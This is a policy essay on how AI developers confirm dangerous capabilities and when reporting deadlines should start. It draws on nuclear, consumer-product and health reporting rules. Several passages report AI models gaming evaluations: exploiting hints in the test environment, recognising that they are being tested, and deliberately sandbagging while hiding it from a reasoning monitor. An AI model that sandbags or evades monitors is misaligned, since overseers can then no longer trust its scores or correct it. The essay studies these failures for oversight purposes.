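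OpenAI caught a different problem before publication. It had tested Astra on SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. The benchmark's public grader couldn't reliably distinguish the intended flaw from others the model might find, so the company used a second AI agent to audit the work.

A developer may next suspect that the answers leaked into the training data. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI thought the perfect score might be inflated, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its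 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

OpenAI can't have finished this replacement test before August, and it reported the results on September 1, so the work probably took weeks rather than months. New test material is easier to find in cybersecurity, because people disclose new flaws all the time. The company with Monday's result would need unpublished research problems, most likely from its own recent projects. OpenAI already has a small test of this kind, made of 41 real bugs that took its researchers hours or days to fix.

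A model can also pick up hints from the test itself. In an OpenAI biology test, the model chose among five candidate proteins without being told how many would bind to a target. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Someone has to read the logs closely to notice a clue like that.

Sometimes the model does complete the task, but the task was too easy. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Experts can check these results quickly because an exploit either works on the real product or doesn't,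 but there is no such simple way to prove that a model can replace a junior researcher.

### How many tasks are enough?

Even if the test is sound, the result could be luck. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 50 percent pass rate, and Monday's model passes 30 of 50 independent tasks. A model whose true rate was 50 percent would do at least that well about 10 percent of the time. If Monday's model instead passes 120 of 200 tasks, its score is still 60 percent, but the chance that a model with a true rate of 50 percent would do at least that well falls to about 0.3 percent.

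Luck averages out as the number of tasks grows. If a model's true success rate is at the 50 percent threshold, the standard deviation of its score on *n* tasks is √(0.25/*n*). A score of 60 percent is then 0.2√*n* standard deviations above the threshold, or 1.4 for 50 tasks and 2.8 for 200. Scores closer to the threshold need many more tasks. For a score of 55 percent, it takes about 300 tasks to get the chance of scoring that high by luck below 5 percent.

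The chance that the model has crossed the threshold also depends on what the company knew beforehand, so the 10 percent figure doesn't mean that chance is 90 percent. If the previous version passed 48 percent of similar tasks and the new one has had much more training, a score of 30 out of 50 is quite believable. If the previous version passed 5 percent, a bug becomes a more likely explanation.

All of this assumes the tasks are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 200 tasks are 20 problems with ten variations each, and a model that solves one variation always solves the other nine. The test then has only 20 independent tasks, so 120 passes out of 200 amount to 12 out of 20. A model with a true pass rate of 50 percent would do at least that well about 25 percent of the time.

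Real tasks usually fall in between. To estimate how many independent tasks a test is equivalent to, statisticians divide the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 200 tasks are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. The chance of a lucky 60 percent is then about 11 percent, and quadrupling the size of the test would have made almost no difference.

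Rerunning a test takes little effort, but it only averages out the randomness in the model's behavior, since a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. It doesn't correct flaws in the test itself. If the answers to 10 of the 50 tasks had leaked and the model could do half of the other 40, it would score about 30 every time, and even a hundred reruns wouldn't reveal that 10 of those points came from leaked answers.

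Tests of research ability tend to be small. Astra scored 78 percent on OpenAI's 41 research bugs, which means it fixed 32 of them. Even if the bugs are independent, that score is consistent with a true rate from about 63 to 88 percent. OpenAI reported that the score was below its indicative threshold for "High" ability in AI self-improvement, the level under Critical. Fixing one more bug would have raised the score by more than two percentage points.

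### Which score counts?

The same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organization ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

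ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains a similar gap for the earlier model, which scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard setup but never fell below 96 percent on the adapted one.

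OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed over the test setup for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 7.8 percent in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran the games with its own settings and reported a much better result. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps the comparison between companies fair.

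Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. But if a safety framework set a threshold at 90 percent on a test like this, the 100 percent score should count as crossing it, because a company's engineers will use whichever setup works best, and so will anyone who steals the model. Seven of the 12 company safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include plans to draw out a model's full ability in tests. A company with such a policy couldn't honestly rely on the 70.3 percent score.

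A company could fairly object that if it tries 20 setups, one of them may do well by luck. Running the winning setup again on fresh tasks addresses this. A company might also correctly argue that a high score with elaborate tools is partly due to the tools, but this matters little for safety, since the people who would use the model can use those tools too.

The scoring rule can affect whether a model reaches a milestone as much as the software does. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave GPT-6 Astra ten long attack scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent. It would therefore have crossed a 75 percent threshold based on the share of scenarios solved at least once, but not one based on the average success rate. One success in several attempts may be enough for an attacker who can try again without getting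 caught, but the average is more informative for a company deciding whether to replace its junior researchers.

Elicitation can go on indefinitely, because someone can always try another prompt or add another tool. But a company needs it mainly to show that a model lacks an ability. Once a model has passed a sound test in one realistic setup, better elicitation can only raise its score, so doing more of it is a poor reason to delay concluding that the model has the ability.

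### Human experts

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. For one set of virology questions, OpenAI relied on an earlier study in which 36 experts averaged 22 percent. It set its indicative threshold at 31 percent, roughly the level that the best fifth of those experts reached. Astra got 56 percent. Because the human scores already existed, the comparison took no extra time.

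Confirming a capability could take weeks if the company doesn't already have human scores for comparison. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and each takes a junior researcher two days. One attempt at every task would take 100 working days, so ten researchers would need two working weeks. A company that expects to reach a milestone should collect these scores in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives rough timings for different kinds of assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers can compare a new model with older ones within days, using mostly automated tests. When a model is close to a threshold, they look for specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings need a closer look.

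Human-uplift trials are much slower. Researchers give one group of novices access to the model and another only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare their performance. They have to recruit volunteers and wait for them to finish, which can take weeks or months if the tasks involve laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. These trials provide the most direct evidence about misuse, but developers can't wait for the results if they have only days to report.

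### Outside reviewers

Outside evaluators can catch mistakes that a company misses or would prefer to miss. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with AI help and spot-checked, collects system cards and evaluators' reports that show how long some evaluators had to test a model before its release. Two nonprofit evaluators are METR, which tests what models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

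| Model release | Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | US government's AI testing center, CAISI | 1 week |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
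| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks by METR's account |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |

These figures mostly show how much time the evaluators got before a launch, which may be less than they needed. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete some of its tests of whether GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. None of the tests in the table lasted 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

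A reviewer can produce useful results before finishing its review. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and shared preliminary findings ten days later. With GPT-5, METR took 22 days to reach the same point.

More time won't always produce agreement. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system. The two teams used different targets and methods, so neither result disproves the other, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have pointed to Irregular's report.

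### Missed capabilities

Low scores, like high ones, can be wrong, and chance is one reason. A model with a true pass rate of 60 percent would pass fewer than half of 50 tasks about 6 percent of the time.

Safety training is a more systematic cause, because a model that refuses to answer a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. The model scored 63 percent, well below the indicative threshold of 80 percent, but 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The adjusted score is deliberately generous, so the true figure is probably between the two and could be on either side of the threshold. A developer can narrow that range by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, if it has one ready.

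A surprisingly low score is as suspect as a surprisingly high one. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the protein test with the revealing variable name, although the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. The Frontier Model Forum says results like this may mean that the test is faulty or the model is underperforming on purpose.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, requires a model to recognize that it's being tested, and models increasingly do. Apollo Research found signs of this recognition in 41 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. A behavioral audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found such signs in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to a summary by hugobowne in *Overview*. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which model is more aware. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more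 signs of awareness than before, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

To find out whether it could catch a model sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told the model to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether it would sandbag on its own, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

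One clean, repeatable success is enough to confirm that a model has a capability. Confirming that it lacks one takes longer, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The Frontier Model Forum notes that, months after release, users may find techniques that bring out abilities the tests missed, and suggests treating results as valid only for a limited time.

### Deciding under doubt

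Companies sometimes act before they have confirmed a capability. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this, but it decided to put the protections in place first and continue testing afterwards.

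OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. By August 7, it was pausing internal work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements, and it had begun to monitor every use in which the model could act as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still described its evidence as preliminary. By then a significant number of training and testing jobs were on hold, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company willing to delay jobs and use this much computing power because of preliminary evidence can also write a letter reporting that evidence. This doesn't settle whether a legal deadline should pause while the company keeps checking.

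Developers sometimes take precautions before a model gets a surprising score. OpenAI's models scored 27 percent on an internal hacking exercise in August 2025 and 76 percent in November. The company then began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three models in that family as High in both cybersecurity and biology. GPT-6 Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four biology tests for the High level. OpenAI thought two of those three tests might have become too easy to be informative, but applied the High label as a precaution.

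This approach makes sense for safeguards but causes a problem for reporting. Once models are close to a threshold, a cautious company could say that it can't rule out that each new model has crossed it, and officials could overlook these notices as easily as the repeat reports that Moran's bill might produce. OpenAI's August announcement was more useful because it named the model and the threshold, and attributed the doubt to test results from the previous few days.

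## When should the clock start?

If OpenAI had been required to report GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability within seven days, the due date would have depended on which of its two announcements started the clock. The report would have been due on August 14 if the clock started with the August 7 announcement, or 25 days later, on September 8, if it started with the September 1 confirmation.

### One result, four deadlines

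Suppose the company with Monday's result checks it at a similar pace. The first high score arrives on day 0. Engineers finish rerunning the test on day 5 and get similar scores. Experts finish reading the tasks and logs on day 20 and agree that the ability is real. On day 30, a committee formally decides that the model has crossed the threshold. A law could start a seven-day window at any of these points.

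| Trigger | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | Day 0, at the first high score | Day 7 |
| Reasonable belief | Day 5, when the reruns agree | Day 12 |
| Knowledge | Day 20, when the experts agree | Day 27 |
| Formal determination | Day 30, when the committee decides | Day 37 |

Changing the trigger can move the deadline by 30 days, while cutting the window from seven days to one would move it by only six. If a formal determination comes 30 days after first observation, a law requiring a report within 24 hours of the determination would set the deadline at day 31, three days later than a law allowing four weeks from first observation.

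Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal starts the clock at first observation. Moran's bill lists both knowledge and reasonable belief, but reasonable belief comes first, so in practice it starts the seven days. Under the FAA's 24-hour rule for aircraft manufacturers and the SEC's cyber rule, the clock starts only once a determination has been made.

The gaps between the four triggers come from the company's own procedures. All four could fall on the same day if one executive read the scores every evening and decided on the spot, while a company with three committees might take two months to get from the first trigger to the last. Starting the clock at a late trigger therefore gives the slowest companies the most time.

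### How sure is sure enough?

"Reasonable belief" has no fixed point on the timeline. Suppose that of 100 first scores as surprising as Monday's, 50 are real. Reruns show that 25 of the false ones were luck, and expert review traces another 20 to leaked answers or faulty tasks.

On day 0, the company should be 50 percent sure its score is real. After the reruns, 50 of the 75 remaining scores are real, so it should be 67 percent sure. After the expert review, 50 of 55 are real, so it should be 91 percent sure. If "reasonable belief" means a one-in-three chance, the clock starts on day 0. If it means "more likely than not," the clock starts on day 5, and if it means 90 percent, the clock starts on day 20. Depending on the definition, the deadline could fall anywhere from day 7 to day 27.

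Real companies won't know these percentages, so writing one into a law would only lead to a different dispute. It would be better to name an event. The law could say, for example, that a developer has a reasonable belief once a second run of the test gives a similar result. An inspector could find the date of that run in the company's records, but would have to read a lot of emails to find out when somebody started to believe the milestone had been reached.

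### Separate deadlines for checking

Some older rules set one deadline for checking and another for reporting. One example is Part 21, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule for companies that build American nuclear plants or supply their safety equipment. Suppose a supplier discovers that a valve doesn't match its specification. According to eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, the supplier has 60 days to work out whether the mismatch could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the supplier must inform a director or senior officer within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC by fax or telephone, and 30 days to send a written report.

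If the supplier can't finish its evaluation within 60 days, it must send an interim report by then, describing the problem and saying when the evaluation will end. So the NRC hears about the valve even if the supplier still can't decide whether it's dangerous. Neither the SEC's cyber rule nor the GDPR has a similar deadline for unfinished evaluations.

The nuclear rule still leaves room for delay. NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* defines "discovery" as the completion of the documents that first identify the problem. If an engineer notices the bad valve on March 2 and finishes the paperwork on March 20, the 60 days start on March 20. The reporting section also sets no limit on how late the completion date in a supplier's interim report can be.

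The generous checking time also did not ensure that companies reported everything. Industry data pointed to "apparent unreported Part 21 defects," according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21*.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, allows much less time. Under the rules in CPSC (2019), a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a dangerous defect. A company that isn't sure may investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency treats the company as knowing whatever a prompt and diligent investigation would have found. A longer investigation postpones the deadline only if the company can show that it reasonably needed the extra time.

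The 24 hours start as soon as the company learns enough, even if that's on the third of the ten days. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions* encourages companies to report while they're still investigating.

The shortest periods are in the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the articles that countries amended that year. Each country must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. The 48 hours describe what a health ministry must be able to do and aren't a separate deadline for each outbreak, although the 24-hour notification period naturally follows the assessment.

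Here is how the three would treat Monday's result if the company used all the time available. The dates assume the company finished any paperwork on day 0.

| Rule | Time to check | Time to report afterwards | Latest first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment | 60 days | 5 working days to tell a senior officer, then 2 days | Day 69, or an interim report by day 60 |
| Consumer products | 10 working days, unless the company can justify more | 24 hours | Day 15 |
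| Disease outbreaks | 48 hours | 24 hours | Day 3 |

Under the nuclear rule, a company that finishes checking on day 60 and finds a serious hazard has until day 69 to notify the NRC, while a company that hasn't finished must write by day 60. A capability rule could avoid this oddity by requiring some notice by the end of the checking period, whatever the company has concluded.

The health rules would require an assessment on day 2, before the engineers had finished their reruns. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because governments only have to decide whether an event "may" be an international emergency. If they have too little information to decide, the amended rules say they "should" keep the WHO advised and consult it. Before 2024, the rules said only that they "may" do so.

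A government must also notify the WHO of any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, and officials don't need to debate whether the case is serious. A capability rule could have a similar list of results that a developer must report at once, such as a working attack on a fully protected operating system. A high score on research tasks would go through the slower check.

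### Nine years of warranty claims

Shimano, the bicycle-parts maker, took far longer than the CPSC's ten working days. In March 2026, it agreed to pay $11.5 million for failing to report cranksets that could come apart during rides. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) gives the agency's account. Shimano received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022, along with dozens of complaints from riders with serious injuries, including broken bones. It changed the cranksets' design and manufacturing nine times during those years to make them less likely to separate, but didn't tell the agency about the problem until it recalled 680,000 of them.

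On these facts, it's hard to believe Shimano needed more time to check. CPSC lists safety-related design changes among the information a company should study when deciding whether to report, and Shimano was making the changes itself. The penalty was about $17 per recalled crankset.

AI developers can also act before they have confirmed a danger, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A law could treat such precautions as evidence of reasonable belief, since a company that restricts a model because of a test result evidently takes the result seriously. But a company might then delay precautions to avoid starting the clock, which would be worse than a late report. It would be safer to require the company to list its precautions, with dates, in the eventual report. An inspector could then ask why the company restricted a model on day 3 but claimed it had no reasonable belief in the danger until day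 20.

### How to delay without lying

A developer could postpone most triggers for months without making a false statement. The simplest way is to test rarely. If a company tests for a capability every six months, and the capability is equally likely to appear at any time in between, the first high score comes three months after the capability appears, on average. Monthly tests would cut that delay to about two weeks. A law can set a maximum interval between tests and require one after any large round of training, but it has to specify how thorough the tests must be. Otherwise, a company could run a weak test every month and find nothing. The outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act could be six months apart, long enough for a model to gain a capability between them.

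A company can also run the test and leave the result unread. Suppose the score arrives on Monday, but the only person responsible for reporting is on holiday until day 20. Under the consumer-product rules, her absence doesn't excuse the company, because CPSC counts information as received once it reaches any employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its importance. CPSC normally allows at most five days, again excluding weekends, for the information to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting. If the researcher who ran the test saw the score on Monday afternoon, the person responsible for reporting should hear of it by the following Monday.

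This approach, known as imputed knowledge, would need to change for AI. Automated systems can run thousands of tests overnight, so a database may contain a score that no employee has seen. The CPSC partly covers this by treating a company as knowing what it would have learned with due care, but then officials have to argue about how often a careful company reads its test results. An AI rule could count a score as received when the company's computers record it.

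Under the nuclear rule, a supplier that discovers a mismatch must tell its customers within five working days of realizing that it lacks the expertise to evaluate it. Outside evaluators could similarly have five working days to send a developer any score above an agreed level.

A company has more room to delay a report through its definition of the milestone than through the number of days it is given. It could require a model to pass all 50 tasks in a set to meet the junior-researcher threshold, so that a model that passed 49 would not count. It could also insist that the "whole job" includes supervising interns. The company might sincerely believe these definitions are right, which would make them hard to challenge afterwards.

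Part 21 handles this with two levels. A "deviation" is any departure from a written technical requirement, and a "defect" is a deviation that could create a substantial safety hazard. A deviation is fairly easy to recognize and starts the checking, while identifying a defect takes judgment. For AI, a regulator could choose a score on a named test, such as 30 out of 50, and require every developer to start checking when a model reached it. The company could keep its own stricter definition of the milestone, but couldn't use it to avoid starting the clock.

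#### The committee that never meets

Finally, a company can complete every test and then delay deciding what the results mean. For example, Gardner Business Media's *GM to Pay $35 Million Fine for Tardy Ignition Switch Recall* explains that carmakers had five days to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration after deciding that a defect existed. General Motors waited more than a decade to report an ignition-switch flaw linked to 13 deaths.

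In its settlement with NHTSA (2014), GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect within the required five working days. It paid a $35 million penalty, then the maximum, or about $13 for each of the 2.6 million vehicles it recalled. The five-day deadline was shorter than most of the AI deadlines under discussion, yet GM reported the defect more than ten years late.

The settlement also required GM to decide on recalls faster and make sure employees reported safety concerns to management. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's acting head said that no "process, or organizational structure" would excuse a company that failed to find and fix safety problems quickly. Regulators made these reasonable demands only after the deaths.

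A cap on checking time would prevent the problem. Suppose a capability law gave developers 14 days to check a result, then treated them as having reached a decision and started the seven-day window. The report on Monday's result would be due on day 21, whether the committee met on day 30, on day 90 or not at all. A company that had disproved the result by day 14 wouldn't have to report it, but one that was still unsure would report the score along with its doubts.

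#### A log with dates

These remedies work only if officials can reconstruct what happened. CPSC requires a company's full report on a dangerous product to include a chronological account, starting with the first information that eventually led to the report. The nuclear rule also requires the written notice to include the date the company obtained the information. A company that waited too long therefore has to reveal the delay or lie about it, and lying is usually much riskier legally than being late.

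These accounts cover only problems that companies reported. For unreported problems, NRC inspectors check whether the company documented its evaluation clearly and whether a finding of no substantial hazard follows from the evidence. The dated, GDPR-style record of AI test results would allow the same check if it also listed who saw each score and why anyone dismissed it. The record should include tests that the company stopped partway, because a manager could otherwise avoid reporting by cancelling a run when early scores were high.

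A company that has already reported late may need an internal monitor to oversee its procedures. Feldman (2026), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*, described how Daikin, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, agreed to pay $8.5 million and appoint an internal compliance monitor to resolve allegations that it had knowingly failed to report a fire hazard immediately. An AI regulator could use a monitor in the same way, although requiring one at companies that had reported on time would make little sense.

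### Why developers would object

Developers have good reason to dislike starting the clock when a result is first observed. Suppose a company tests ten versions of its models a month for 40 abilities each. If just 1 percent of those 400 results are falsely high, it would have four false alarms a month, or 48 a year. Six such companies would produce 288 a year, which is within the range planned for in the 2024 coordinated-disclosure proposal, but officials would have to read all of them to find perhaps two or three that mattered.

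Companies subject to the CPSC's rules already complain about the time allowed. *Peloton Pays CPSC $19 Million for Failure to Report*, a law firm's article in National Law Review about the exercise-equipment company, says that even ten days "can be a very short time" to comply. Potomac Law Group's *New CPSC Takes Shape* warns that a company risks large penalties if it delays a report to look for the root cause, even in good faith. AI companies would get the same advice from their own lawyers and might report every strange score to be safe.

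The more serious objection is that an early trigger could discourage testing, since the easiest way to have fewer false alarms is to run fewer tests. Required intervals would protect scheduled tests, but researchers also find abilities by trying things out of curiosity, which no law can schedule. If an odd result means a week of meetings with lawyers, a manager may prefer that researchers not experiment. It's hard to say how often this would happen, since companies also need to know what their models can do to sell them.

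Part of the answer is to make reporting less threatening. CPSC lets a company report a product while denying that it is defective. CPSC also says that many reports lead to no corrective action, and it generally can't publish what a company tells it unless there is, for example, a settlement or a formal legal complaint.

The first high score should also start the checking without being reportable straight away. In the example of 100 surprising scores, the reruns expose 25 false ones by day 5. If the law lets a company drop those, it would report only the other 75, 25 of them false, even under a seven-day window that starts at first observation. A trigger of reasonable belief would produce the same number of reports, but each would be due five days later. The engineer who got an odd result on Friday would have to log it and rerun the test the following week, and would need the lawyers only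 if the score held up.

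## What does each day of waiting cost?

While a developer checks a result or waits for a deadline, its models keep improving and its staff keep using them. The improvement is easier to quantify because researchers already measure how fast models improve.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The model itself may work much faster, so one with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

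METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, gives a slower doubling time of roughly seven months. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

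### Growth during the wait

If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*w*/*D*) during a wait of *w* days. With a doubling time of 120 days, it grows about 0.6 percent per day. The table also shows a doubling time of 210 days and a hypothetical case in which AI research runs at ten times its present speed.

| Wait | Growth if the horizon doubles every 120 days | Growth if it doubles every 210 days | Horizon at ten times the 120-day pace |
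|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2% | 1% | 1.2 times as long |
| 7 days | 4% | 2% | 1.5 times |
| 15 days | 9% | 5% | 2.4 times |
| 30 days | 19% | 10% | 5.7 times |
| 90 days | 68% | 35% | 181 times |

At the 120-day pace, a company whose best model has a ten-hour horizon would reach just under 11 hours after 15 days and nearly 17 after 90. The difference between a three-day and a seven-day window is tiny by comparison.

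Real progress comes in jumps. Suppose the company finishes a better internal model every 60 days, each with a horizon about 41 percent longer than the last. There is then a one-in-four chance that it finishes a new model during a 15-day wait, in which case the report would no longer describe the company's best model when it arrived.

The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so time horizons would grow by 8 to 10 percent during a 15-day wait. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals about 144 days of progress at the 120-day pace, so it could shift the date when a model seems to cross a threshold by far more than the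 few days that might be added to or cut from the deadline.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. If Naam is right, the table overstates how fast models are getting better at a junior researcher's job.

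A model that can complete 9 percent longer tasks isn't necessarily 9 percent more dangerous, either. The scores of OpenAI's models on the company's internal hacking exercise nearly tripled between August and November 2025, so a quarterly report filed in August would soon have been badly out of date.

Continued use during the wait is easier to count. If 300 engineers use Monday's model to write training code, a seven-day wait includes five working days, or 1,500 engineer-days of work with a possibly misaligned model. An earlier report would reduce that number only if it led somebody to restrict the model.

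### If AI speeds up AI research

At ten times the normal pace, AI developers would make 150 days of ordinary progress in 15 days. A quarterly summary could be out of date by 900 days of ordinary progress, or nearly two and a half years' worth.

The tenfold figure is an assumption from scenarios such as AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models also predict many years of progress within months, but these predictions assume that AI agents have automated the research.

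Estimates of the present speed-up are much lower. According to Newsroom America, METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that researchers at both organizations are very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

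Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that individual Anthropic researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive with coding agents, since contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. A company's overall progress could speed up by less than that, for example if researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

At twice the ordinary pace, developers make 30 days of progress in 15 days. But it would be wrong to double today's growth rate to reflect this. Companies used AI to help build some of the models METR measured, so the four-month doubling time already includes some of the speed-up.

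#### The jump in pretraining loss

The strongest sign of acceleration is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate with a colleague that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By this measure, 15 days now bring as much progress as about 106 days did at the earlier rate.

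That sounds close to the tenfold scenario, but loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that time through later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about later training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's losses in response to OpenAI's, and he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it.

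Another possible explanation for the jump is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the postponed gains all at once, as gw (2026) suggests in a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*. If so, the sevenfold rate may not last, and it would be a bad basis for estimating how much next year's delays will matter.

Broader measures of ability don't settle whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures because of models that reason step by step. By August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, according to IFP, although Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had moved to a higher trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reported that two indices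 of ability still showed no break to match OpenAI's losses in December.

The 120-day doubling time is therefore the better guide for now. If it shortens, AI capabilities will advance further before any fixed reporting deadline.

### Steps that nobody can undo

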